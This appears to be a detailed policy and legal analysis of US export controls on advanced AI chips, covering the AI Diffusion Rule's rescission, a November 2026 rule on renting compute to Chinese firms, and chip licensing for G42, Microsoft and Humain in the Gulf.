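A universal VEU with 500,000 chips could place fewer of them in one unlisted country than a national VEU could have had there in the first quarter of 2025, so such a company might have done better not to apply for universal status. The percentage limits applied only to universal VEUs, and BIS opened national VEU status to companies from anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, including American ones. An American company that wanted to concentrate its foreign business in Malaysia could have applied for national status there and aimed for 320,000 chips, but the process would have been slower and each additional country would have required a separate approval.

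National VEU limits also applied to each country separately, so a company with approvals in four countries could have had 1.28 million H100s across them in 2027, compared with 500,000 for the American company with 2 million. Based on the limits alone, many companies could have had more chips as national VEUs. The main attraction of universal status was that one approval covered most of the world and the limits grew with the company.

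### Did the rule privilege American companies?

Patel and colleagues called the rule "unabashedly nationalistic" and thought BIS had designed it to give Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign providers. They also described it as regulatory capture, a charge that depends on how the companies lobbied as well as on what the rule required. The text supports a narrower claim, because companies from the 18 partner countries got nearly everything that American companies got:

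| | American company | Company from another listed country | Company from an unlisted country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could apply for universal VEU status | Yes | Yes | No |
| VEU approvals needed to build in five unlisted countries | One | One | Five |
| Had to keep half its computing in the United States | Yes, as a universal VEU | No | No |
| Had to give BIS a customer list for VEU status | Only as a national VEU | Only as a national VEU | Yes |
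| Needed an arrangement between its government and Washington for VEU status | No | No | Yes |

A French company would have had more freedom than an American one in choosing where to put its chips. With universal status and 2 million H100s, the French company would have had to keep 1.5 million in listed countries, but it could have put all 1.5 million in France. An American company with the same status and number of chips would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States.

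The rule treated companies from unlisted countries much less favorably, and not only in the number of approvals. BIS planned to decide complete universal applications within about 30 days and could not attach conditions to the original approval beyond those in its published annex. It made no such promises to applicants for national status, and it could set extra requirements based on the location's risks. A national VEU could also lose its status if either government ended the arrangement between them. CSIS added that the hyperscalers already had most of the necessary compliance and security systems.

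The rule is less clear about ordinary licenses. One paragraph gives companies headquartered in listed countries a presumption of approval without a cap, even for data centers elsewhere. The next paragraph applies the country allocation to shipments to any unlisted destination. Both paragraphs would cover an American company without VEU status that was building in Malaysia. BIS's explanation of the rule ties the allocation to the buyer's headquarters, which would exempt the American company, but in its example of company ABC, every licensed chip counts against the host country's allocation. If the allocation depends on headquarters, companies from listed countries had another advantage.

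Because VEUs were separate from the country allocations, an American hyperscaler could not use up the chips available to local buyers. A local company with national VEU status was likewise protected from other buyers in its country. But once unapproved buyers had used their 49,900 chips, a country could add more only through small orders, assurances to the US government, or companies that the US government had approved. If the country had no national VEU, all of those companies would have been from listed countries.

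Companies from 19 countries had the same legal right to universal status, but the largest could benefit most from it. A Japanese cloud company with 100,000 chips had the same right as Microsoft, but it could have placed only 7,000 of them in India. The companies with fleets large enough to benefit were mostly American, although being American did not guarantee a benefit, as Oracle's difficulty in Malaysia shows.

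### The decision not to enforce the rule

BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and some of the new exceptions and authorizations were available immediately. To prepare for the new system, BIS put up a public dashboard to track the country allocations, and on January 29 the Census Bureau announced separate export-filing codes for universal and national VEUs, as described in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

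The incoming Trump administration heard objections to the rule from Nvidia, Oracle and several US allies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rewrite AI Chip Curbs Reviled by Nvidia and US Allies* (2025). India and Israel had complained about their exclusion from the most favored group. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, supported the rule's main aims at the end of April and warned that even a short pause in the controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling, though it acknowledged that the rule's complexity worried American partners.

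On May 7 a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the administration planned to rescind the rule. The spokesperson called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, and Nvidia welcomed the decision (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Officials had not yet settled on the replacement, which could have been a new rule or an executive order, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) reported that the new version would probably focus on direct negotiations.

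The day after the spokesperson's statement, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy described several competing factions within the administration. They doubted that officials could negotiate with dozens of countries at once. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and had failed to reach a broader agreement with the UAE government.

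The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally announced the rule's rescission on May 13 in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the agency, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's main reasons were that the requirements would have burdened companies and held back American innovation, and that they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips for Chinese AI models, and on diversion through supply chains.

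These reasons match the complaints from companies and foreign governments. *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*, an Associated Press report published by PBS, presented the decision as a response to those complaints. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. The administration may also have wanted to use chips as a bargaining tool in individual deals, which would have been harder if published allocations applied equally to every unlisted country.

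BIS did not repeal anything that day, despite the title of the press release. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in *BIS begins rescinding AI diffusion rule and issues guidance on Huawei ICs* that the regulations would stay in place until BIS published a notice in the Federal Register, and that BIS had set no date for the notice or the replacement. *Sovereign by necessity*, a paper from August 2026, found that the administration had put no successor framework in place and that the legal authority to control chips and models was unaffected. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, 18 months after the announcement.

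## Which rules now decide who may run advanced chips abroad?

A rule that BIS published on November 19, 2026 now determines most of who may run advanced chips abroad. It requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files reports. In every foreign country, it also requires a license for chips going to a data center that will supply more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, which in practice mostly means Chinese companies. This second requirement applies to American cloud companies too. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule.

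### Eighteen months without a replacement

After BIS's press release of May 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations, so a company that ignored it was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce it. That promise carried considerable weight because the Commerce Department alone investigates violations of the EAR and enforces the regulations, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted. But BIS could have changed its mind, and the law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own judgments about the risk. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules.

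Meanwhile, BIS reviewed large sales one at a time, including those to the Gulf states. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that between January 2025 and June 2026 the government increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool, after previously using them mainly for national security. Individual licensing suits that purpose because officials can make different demands of each government.

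The promise also created doubt about whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy advanced chips. BIS tried to end that doubt with its guidance of May 31, 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments* reported that nobody knew how many chips had left in the preceding year. BIS did not try to recover them. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, genuine data-center operators that otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using and servicing the chips they had.

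BIS had promised a simpler replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. On February 26, 2026, it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). In March, press reports described a draft worldwide licensing system in which orders would be sorted into tiers by size and the largest buyers would be asked to invest in the United States. No such system had taken effect by December. In November, BIS withdrew the worldwide license requirement and singled out five countries instead.

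### Who wrote the November rule

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. Treasury is not among the departments that regularly review chip licenses with BIS, so the rule also shifted some influence to Treasury.

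Events at Nvidia may partly explain the timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving the company's former chief executive. Stan linked the scandal to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. But BIS had been asking cloud providers about remote access since 2023, and the problem was well known before the scandal.

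The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules use "AI". BIS made the change because of an executive order, and it does not limit the rule to some future kind of system.

Morrison Foerster explained that the rule restores the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adds the five new countries. For the most powerful data-center chips, this produces the following pattern:

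| Destination | Recipient headquartered in the United States | Recipient headquartered elsewhere outside D:5 and Macau | Recipient with headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| D:5 country or Macau | License | License | License |
| D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5, A:5 and A:6 | License | License | License |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | No license if the exporter files reports | License | License |
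| Other foreign countries | No license | No license | License |

Where the table shows "no license", an exporter still needs one if the data center will exceed the limit on computing for Chinese customers.

The exclusion for American companies covers only the five new countries. An American cloud company therefore needs a license to send chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, both in group D:4, but not to send them to Malaysia.

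### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data center that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS set the limit at 12 million TPP. For H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center could rent at most 757 H100s to these customers. For Nvidia's GB300, one of the newest chips, SemiAnalysis's estimates imply a limit of about 200. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, the number of chips allowed will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the limit.

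A company would struggle to train one of the largest models with this much computing. At 8-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reaching that number would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 67 million seconds, or about 2.1 years

That assumes the chips always run at their theoretical peak, which they do not. The limit therefore also applies to customers who are far from training such a model. This seems deliberate, since the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. It was concerned about help with weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms.

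The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster described linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. A hyperscaler with three connected sites near Singapore might have to count them together. A Chinese company could still rent 7,570 H100s by taking 757 from each of ten unconnected operators, but it would have trouble using them for one large training run without connecting them.

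It is less clear whether computing for several customers is added together. BIS's explanation refers to computing provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate limit on computing for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers rent 500 H100s each, the operator is over the limit if they are counted together and well under it if they are counted separately. A careful operator would count them together. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies ask BIS about the limit and how to add up computing, and that operators with several sites consider keeping computing for these customers separate.

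#### How the rule gets around the 2009 opinion

The November rule requires a license for the chips because of what the data center will do with them. It does not directly reverse BIS's position that renting out computing is not an export.

BIS regulates chips already abroad through the concept of an in-country transfer, which can include a change in how an item is used as well as in who has it. If a data center in Thailand receives its chips for local customers and a year later agrees to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, the new use requires a license even though the chips stay in the same racks. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another company, must obtain the license, even if it had no part in the original sale.

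Operators cannot avoid the rule by buying servers assembled abroad. Under the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content can fall outside US control. But Morrison Foerster explained that companies may not rely on those provisions here if they know of a prohibited use.

#### The exemption for recommendation systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show users. It reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping company could therefore run its recommendations on more than 758 H100s in Singapore.

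The exemption may be hard to check. The same chips can be used to recommend videos one day and train a language model the next, and an operator that does not monitor its customers' work may not notice the change. Operators with large Chinese customers now need to know who ultimately owns each customer and, if they rely on the exemption, what that customer is running.

BIS will review applications under the limit case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary faced under the 2023 policy when it tried to buy the same chips. BIS called the new control a "logical extension" of the old one, but a Chinese company may find it easier to get permission to rent a large cluster than to buy one.

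### The five countries and the American exclusion

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS mentions no minimum quantity in its summary. Gayed reported that BIS also deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, which had covered about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer. A Malaysian university would therefore apparently need a license even for a small order.

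American companies do not need an authorization if someone files the required reports. This exclusion covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, so the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company and a small American start-up would both qualify.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required an American company with universal VEU status to stay within the 7 percent limit in Malaysia and to follow the security annex. The version of the annex on CustomsMobile required a company and its staff to have no ties to foreign military or military-intelligence users covered by the EAR. BIS's summary of the November rule gives reporting as the only condition for the exclusion. If the full conditions are that light, American companies have gained a great deal of freedom in these five countries.

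Companies from partner countries have lost ground to American ones. The AI Diffusion Rule gave a French or Japanese cloud company nearly the same rights as an American one. Now a Japanese company needs a license for a data center in Singapore, just as a Singaporean company does. The older headquarters test was used only to exclude companies, but in these five countries an American headquarters now also helps a company qualify.

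#### Who files the reports

Press accounts and the lawyers' account differ on who must file reports. Stan wrote that American companies must file them monthly to keep their exemption. Morrison Foerster wrote that the duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. BIS's summary lists the reports as a requirement but doesn't name who files them.

Morrison Foerster's account is probably right. Without the exclusion, the EAR would require the exporter to apply for the license, so it makes sense for the exporter to file the report that replaces it. In many cases, who files will make no difference, because an American cloud company that ships its own servers to its own data center is both the exporter and the recipient. But if it buys from a server maker that ships directly to Malaysia, the server maker would normally file. Gayed located the requirement in section 743.10 of the EAR and gave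 December 1, 2026 as the start of the first monthly cycle.

The rules are also not entirely clear about data centers that one company owns and another uses. BIS's summary refers to chips "destined to" American companies, while Morrison Foerster refers to American "ultimate consignees or end users". If an American end user is enough, a Malaysian company might be able to buy chips without a license by renting them all to an American company. That would give local operators a reason to rent computing capacity to the hyperscalers.

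### Two orders for the same city

Suppose two invented companies, Selat and Granite, each order 250 servers for new data centers in Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia. Selat is Malaysian and has no Chinese owners, and Granite is American. Each server contains eight H100s, so each order comes to 2,000 chips, or about 31.7 million TPP.

Selat's supplier has to apply for a license because the servers are going to Malaysia. Before applying, it will want to know who owns Selat and who its customers are. BIS can attach conditions to the license, as it did when it required buyers of H200s in China to screen their remote users.

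Granite's supplier does not need a license just because the servers are going to Malaysia. It checks that Granite or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, then ships the servers and files its reports. But it also has to consider Granite's customers, because the limit on computing for Chinese companies applies to data centers "wherever located".

Now suppose each company plans to rent 500 H100s to a Chinese game developer. That is about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, so neither company needs a license because of the rental's size. Selat must still meet any conditions on the license it needed to import the servers, and BIS could use those conditions to prohibit Chinese customers. Granite has no license, so it has no such conditions to meet.

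If Granite instead plans to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI laboratory, those chips total about 15.8 million TPP and Granite loses this advantage. An exporter that knows of the plan needs a license. On a plain reading, the license must cover the whole order, because BIS applies the test to the whole data center rather than to the chips the customer will use. Granite could avoid this by renting the laboratory no more than 757 H100s.

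A year later, Selat has its servers and its 500-chip customer. Another Chinese company asks for 300 more chips. The total would be 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP, so if the two customers count together, Selat should get a license before it agrees.

| | Selat (Malaysian) | Granite (American) |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the servers | Exporter needs a license | Exporter files reports |
| Renting 500 H100s to Chinese companies | No additional license, but BIS may have set conditions | No license |
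| Planning to rent them 1,000 H100s | License, case-by-case review | License, case-by-case review |
| Going over the limit after delivery | License for the change of use | License for the change of use |

So the American exclusion does not lift the duty concerning Chinese customers. BIS stated the exclusion only for the five-country requirement, and the limit on renting is in a different part of the EAR, new section 744.24. The exclusion mainly benefits Granite by letting it receive 2,000 chips, or 20,000, without asking the US government first. Selat has to ask each time or get a license large enough to cover its plans. The US rule gives the Malaysian government no decision to make on either order, whereas the 2024 VEU process involved the host government.

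### Services that were already running

Some data centers were already above the limit when the rule came out. To continue, their operators must obtain a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) within 90 days of November 19, a deadline Gayed calculated as February 17, 2027. Applying by then is not enough, so an operator with a large Chinese customer depends on how quickly BIS processes what may be a sudden influx of applications.

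BIS says that operators without a license will "face future export restrictions". This suggests that BIS would cut off their supply of new chips, which would be serious for a growing cloud company. The statement does not clearly establish that continuing an existing rental past the deadline would itself break the law, but a careful operator would assume that it would. Operators should also be cautious about adding Chinese customers during the 90-day grace period, because it covers only services that existed before publication.

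BIS had considered such rentals outside the EAR for 17 years, so operators have some reason to feel badly treated. Morrison Foerster found that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. If BIS acted on those assertions, an operator could be in trouble for past as well as future business. The firm also questioned how the exemption for recommendation systems fits with the 90-day deadline.

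Shipments already on their way have a separate grace period of 30 days, with conditions.

### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule removed the worldwide license requirement, the country allocations and the controls on model weights. An American company can now train its largest models in a foreign data center without the permission that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required outside the listed countries. It may still need a license for the chips.

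BIS kept two parts of the old rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is an exception to license requirements for companies involved in manufacturing advanced chips. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which lets BIS apply the new requirements to chips made abroad.

#### Does data center VEU status survive?

Universal and national VEU status almost certainly ended in November. The AI Diffusion Rule created both, and their conditions refer to the rule's list of favored countries. Gayed reported that BIS had deleted that list.

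The original validated end-user (VEU) status, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), may have survived. In explaining the November rule, the Bureau (BIS) said it was rescinding "regulatory changes implemented by the AI Diffusion rule", which would restore the 2024 version. Gayed disagrees, but inconsistently, because the same article describes BIS as removing the VEU caps, which only the AI Diffusion Rule had.

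BIS's wording makes it more likely that the original program survived, but it isn't conclusive. An operator would have to check the amended section 748.15 before relying on the program. The answer matters more than it did in 2024 because chips sent to Malaysia and the other four new countries now require a license. If the program survived, it should therefore cover those countries, and a company like Selat could seek one approval for years of deliveries. That would bring Selat closer to the position that Granite has automatically. If BIS abolished the program, Selat will depend on individual licenses.

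#### Countries that design their own chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made it harder for a government to escape these rules by having a local company design an AI chip and a foreign factory make it. Chip factories and the companies that package chips must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption if BIS has not approved or authorized the designer, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. A Malaysian designer could therefore need U.S. government approval to have its own chip made in Taiwan.

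### What other governments and Congress can do

BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The measures it may take against them include:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies and people involved.

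Import restrictions are well outside the usual work of an export control agency. They would let the United States punish a country's other industries for what happens in its data centers. The threat also affects governments in the "other foreign countries" row of the table, which have an incentive to supervise their data centers strictly so that the Secretary of Commerce does not add them to the list of five countries.

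Anyone can send BIS comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before the comments came in. Operators cannot wait for the outcome, and the February 17 deadline for existing services comes four weeks after comments close.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), calling it an important step and saying that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

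The rule probably leaves one of them open. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data center in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would extend the export control statute to remote access. BIS could then regulate the rental directly, without tying every restriction to a movement or new use of the chips. A statute would also be harder to undo than the AI Diffusion Rule, which one administration issued and the next abandoned within four months.

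Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill. The Washington Sun reported in early December 2026 that lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval before going ahead.

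## What do the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia show?

The Gulf is the fullest case of American companies running chips abroad under security conditions. BIS relied on ordinary licenses there and, from July 2026, on a special list for the UAE. As far as the public record shows, it did not use VEU status. The UAE first got large numbers of advanced chips through Microsoft, and an Emirati company, G42, later got permission to buy many of its own. G42's current permission runs out on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends it, and BIS has told the company to become American or apply again.

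The published figures for the Gulf measure announced capacity, licensed chips or installed chips. Governments and companies announce capacity years before anyone builds it. BIS then licenses the number of chips a company may buy, and the chips are installed later. Announced capacity runs to millions of chips, while the only published count of installed chips, from Microsoft, is equivalent to about 6,800 H100s.

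### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 is an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat, which went to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

The conditions mostly concerned China. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) relayed press reports that the investment had required negotiation with the Biden administration and that G42 had agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI systems. In 2023, G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department to scale back in China. Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024) reported that officials favored the deal because it displaced Huawei.

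The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, the parties are G42 and Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) described it as binding and said that both governments had been closely consulted. It commits the companies to meet or exceed American standards on:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
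- checks on customers' identities.

According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. A private company thus took on some of the supervision that BIS would otherwise have had to do.

The investment had no published chip count. Microsoft and G42 each obtained export licenses for the UAE under the Biden administration, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), but G42's figures are not public.

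### The May 2025 agreements

On May 15, 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 10-square-mile, 5-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said that G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies, and that the computing would be reserved for American hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers".

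Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, made the American role sound larger. In a U.S. Department of Commerce statement, he said that American companies would operate the data centers and offer American-managed cloud services throughout the region. The National (2025) reported that he set a looser condition on social media, where he said that any such data center must work with operators and cloud providers approved by the US government. He gave Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business as examples. This condition allows the US government to approve an Emirati operator, which it later did.

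The chip numbers come from unnamed sources describing a draft. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 20 percent and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. Over three years, that comes to:

- G42: 100,000 × 3 = 300,000 chips
- American companies: 400,000 × 3 = 1.2 million chips.

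Fortune (2025) put G42's share over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. The two reports are consistent because each of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips has nearly four times the TPP of an H100.

In return, the draft required G42 to build a similar data center in the United States for every one it built at home. According to the White House, as reported by Fast Company Middle East, the UAE would invest in American data centers at least as large as those at home and bring its security rules closer to American ones. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

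Saudi Arabia made its own agreement the same week, announcing $600 billion of commitments to the United States, including large chip purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The main Saudi buyer is Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In a press release, Humain spoke of 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, but BIS had licensed none of them.

### Microsoft's licenses

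Licenses came slowly, and American companies got them first. In a post on its $15.2 billion investment in the UAE, Microsoft said it had used its Biden-era licenses to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

The A100 is an older chip, so these numbers look larger than they are. Its TPP is 4,992, a little under a third of the H100's. On that basis:

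- 21,500 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 6,800 H100s
- 60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 19,000 H100s

The second license would cover only about 5,000 GB300s. Microsoft did not explain its conversion, and another measure of performance would give a somewhat different number.

Microsoft uses the chips in its own data centers. It sells access to its models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and works with G42 to serve Emirati government bodies, businesses and consumers. An Emirati ministry can therefore use the chips without owning them, on terms Microsoft sets within the conditions of its license.

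In October 2025, Semafor reported that the US government had approved further exports worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle. The UAE had agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States in return. G42 was left waiting, even though it built its data centers with Western hardware only, barred Chinese nationals from working there and monitored changes in computing use that might show a customer training a very large model. These security measures resemble what BIS had asked of VEU applicants a year earlier. G42's experience suggests that meeting the technical standard was not enough to get chips.

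Microsoft called its own approval a "first step" toward Emirati access, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*.

### Stargate UAE

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster. G42 (2025) said it is building the cluster for OpenAI in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI is therefore the main intended user. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

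It is less clear who will own the chips. G42's chief executive said in January 2026 that the first deliveries under G42's own license would bring the first 200 megawatts into operation, which suggests that G42 will own at least some of the chips. A G42-owned chip in a cluster built for OpenAI would count as Emirati in a table of licenses, even if OpenAI ran models on it.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

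On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. At a TPP of roughly 60,000 per chip:

35,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 133,000 H100s

G42's license was about seven times the size of the one Microsoft had received in September and slightly larger than the AI Diffusion Rule's cap for a single national VEU at the time. But G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain's 35,000 chips were about 6 percent of the 600,000 it had mentioned.

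Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security, added that the Commerce Department reportedly gave its approval only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

G42 later accepted closer supervision. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that the company had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its clusters to break US export rules. Under the 2024 VEU rule, operators would have sent BIS reports twice a year.

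At the same hearing, Democrats brought up a deal in which a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, shortly before President Trump returned to office. Helberg denied that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. TNW noted that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. The purchase still makes it harder to know what persuaded Washington.

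In Saudi Arabia, the American companies are often customers. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, a summary of other outlets' reports, named xAI as the first customer of a planned data center of about 500 megawatts in the kingdom. Humain would host xAI, whereas Microsoft is the host in its relationship with an Emirati ministry.

### The July 2026 list

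In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, alongside traditional American allies. Its rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), kept a license requirement for AI chips going to the UAE but exempted named recipients. Saudi Arabia stayed in D:4, so an American company still needs a license to send chips there.

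| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license? | Expiry date | Easier access to other sensitive goods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Yes | None | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | None | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | April 6, 2027 | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | – | No |
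| Other companies | No, but they may apply to join the list | – | No |

The list works much like a VEU program, except that the Secretary of Commerce decides on new entries within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, each of which could block a VEU application, have no vote.

The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors. An Emirati ministry could therefore buy its own chips, but a state-owned oil company would have to apply, seek a license or rent from a company on the list.

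Commentators disagreed about how much the rule loosened export controls. Just Security wrote that it gave the Emirati government and G42 near-unfettered access to chips, and that the security conditions on earlier shipments no longer applied. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), stressed that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the country. Both are right, because a company on the list faces no limit on how many chips it can buy, while an unlisted Emirati start-up has gained almost nothing.

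Approval does not override part 744 of the EAR, which now includes the November limit on renting to Chinese companies. If, as seems likely, BIS made no other changes to the UAE list in November, Microsoft and G42 can bring in as many chips as they like but need a license before a data center exceeds that limit.

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027 or apply again. Morgan Lewis pointed out that the rule does not define the phrase. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to TNW, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that setting up a new company in the United States was another option. G42 declined to comment. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own part of G42, so minority American ownership has evidently not been enough to meet the requirement.

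### What is running in late 2026

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes the UAE's ambassador to Washington as saying that the first batch of advanced chips has arrived and more are coming. He gave no number. Just Security found that only this first batch had reached G42 before the July rule. On October 26, 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as expected that year.

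| Project | Announced | Licensed | Delivered or installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of spending, 2023 to 2029 | About 25,800 H100s in all by September 2025 | About 6,800 H100s by November 2025 |
| G42's own chips | 100,000 a year in the draft agreement | 35,000 GB300s (about 133,000 H100s) | A first batch of unknown size |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | No separate figure | First 200 megawatts still expected in October 2026 |
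| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts, or about 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips | No separate figure | Stargate UAE under construction |
| Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | 35,000 GB300s (about 133,000 H100s) | Some chips since December 2025, number unknown |

The estimate of 2.5 million chips is from Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research institute RAND. The rows of the table overlap because some of G42's chips are meant for Stargate UAE, which is part of the campus. The licensed figures are no longer a limit for companies on the July list.

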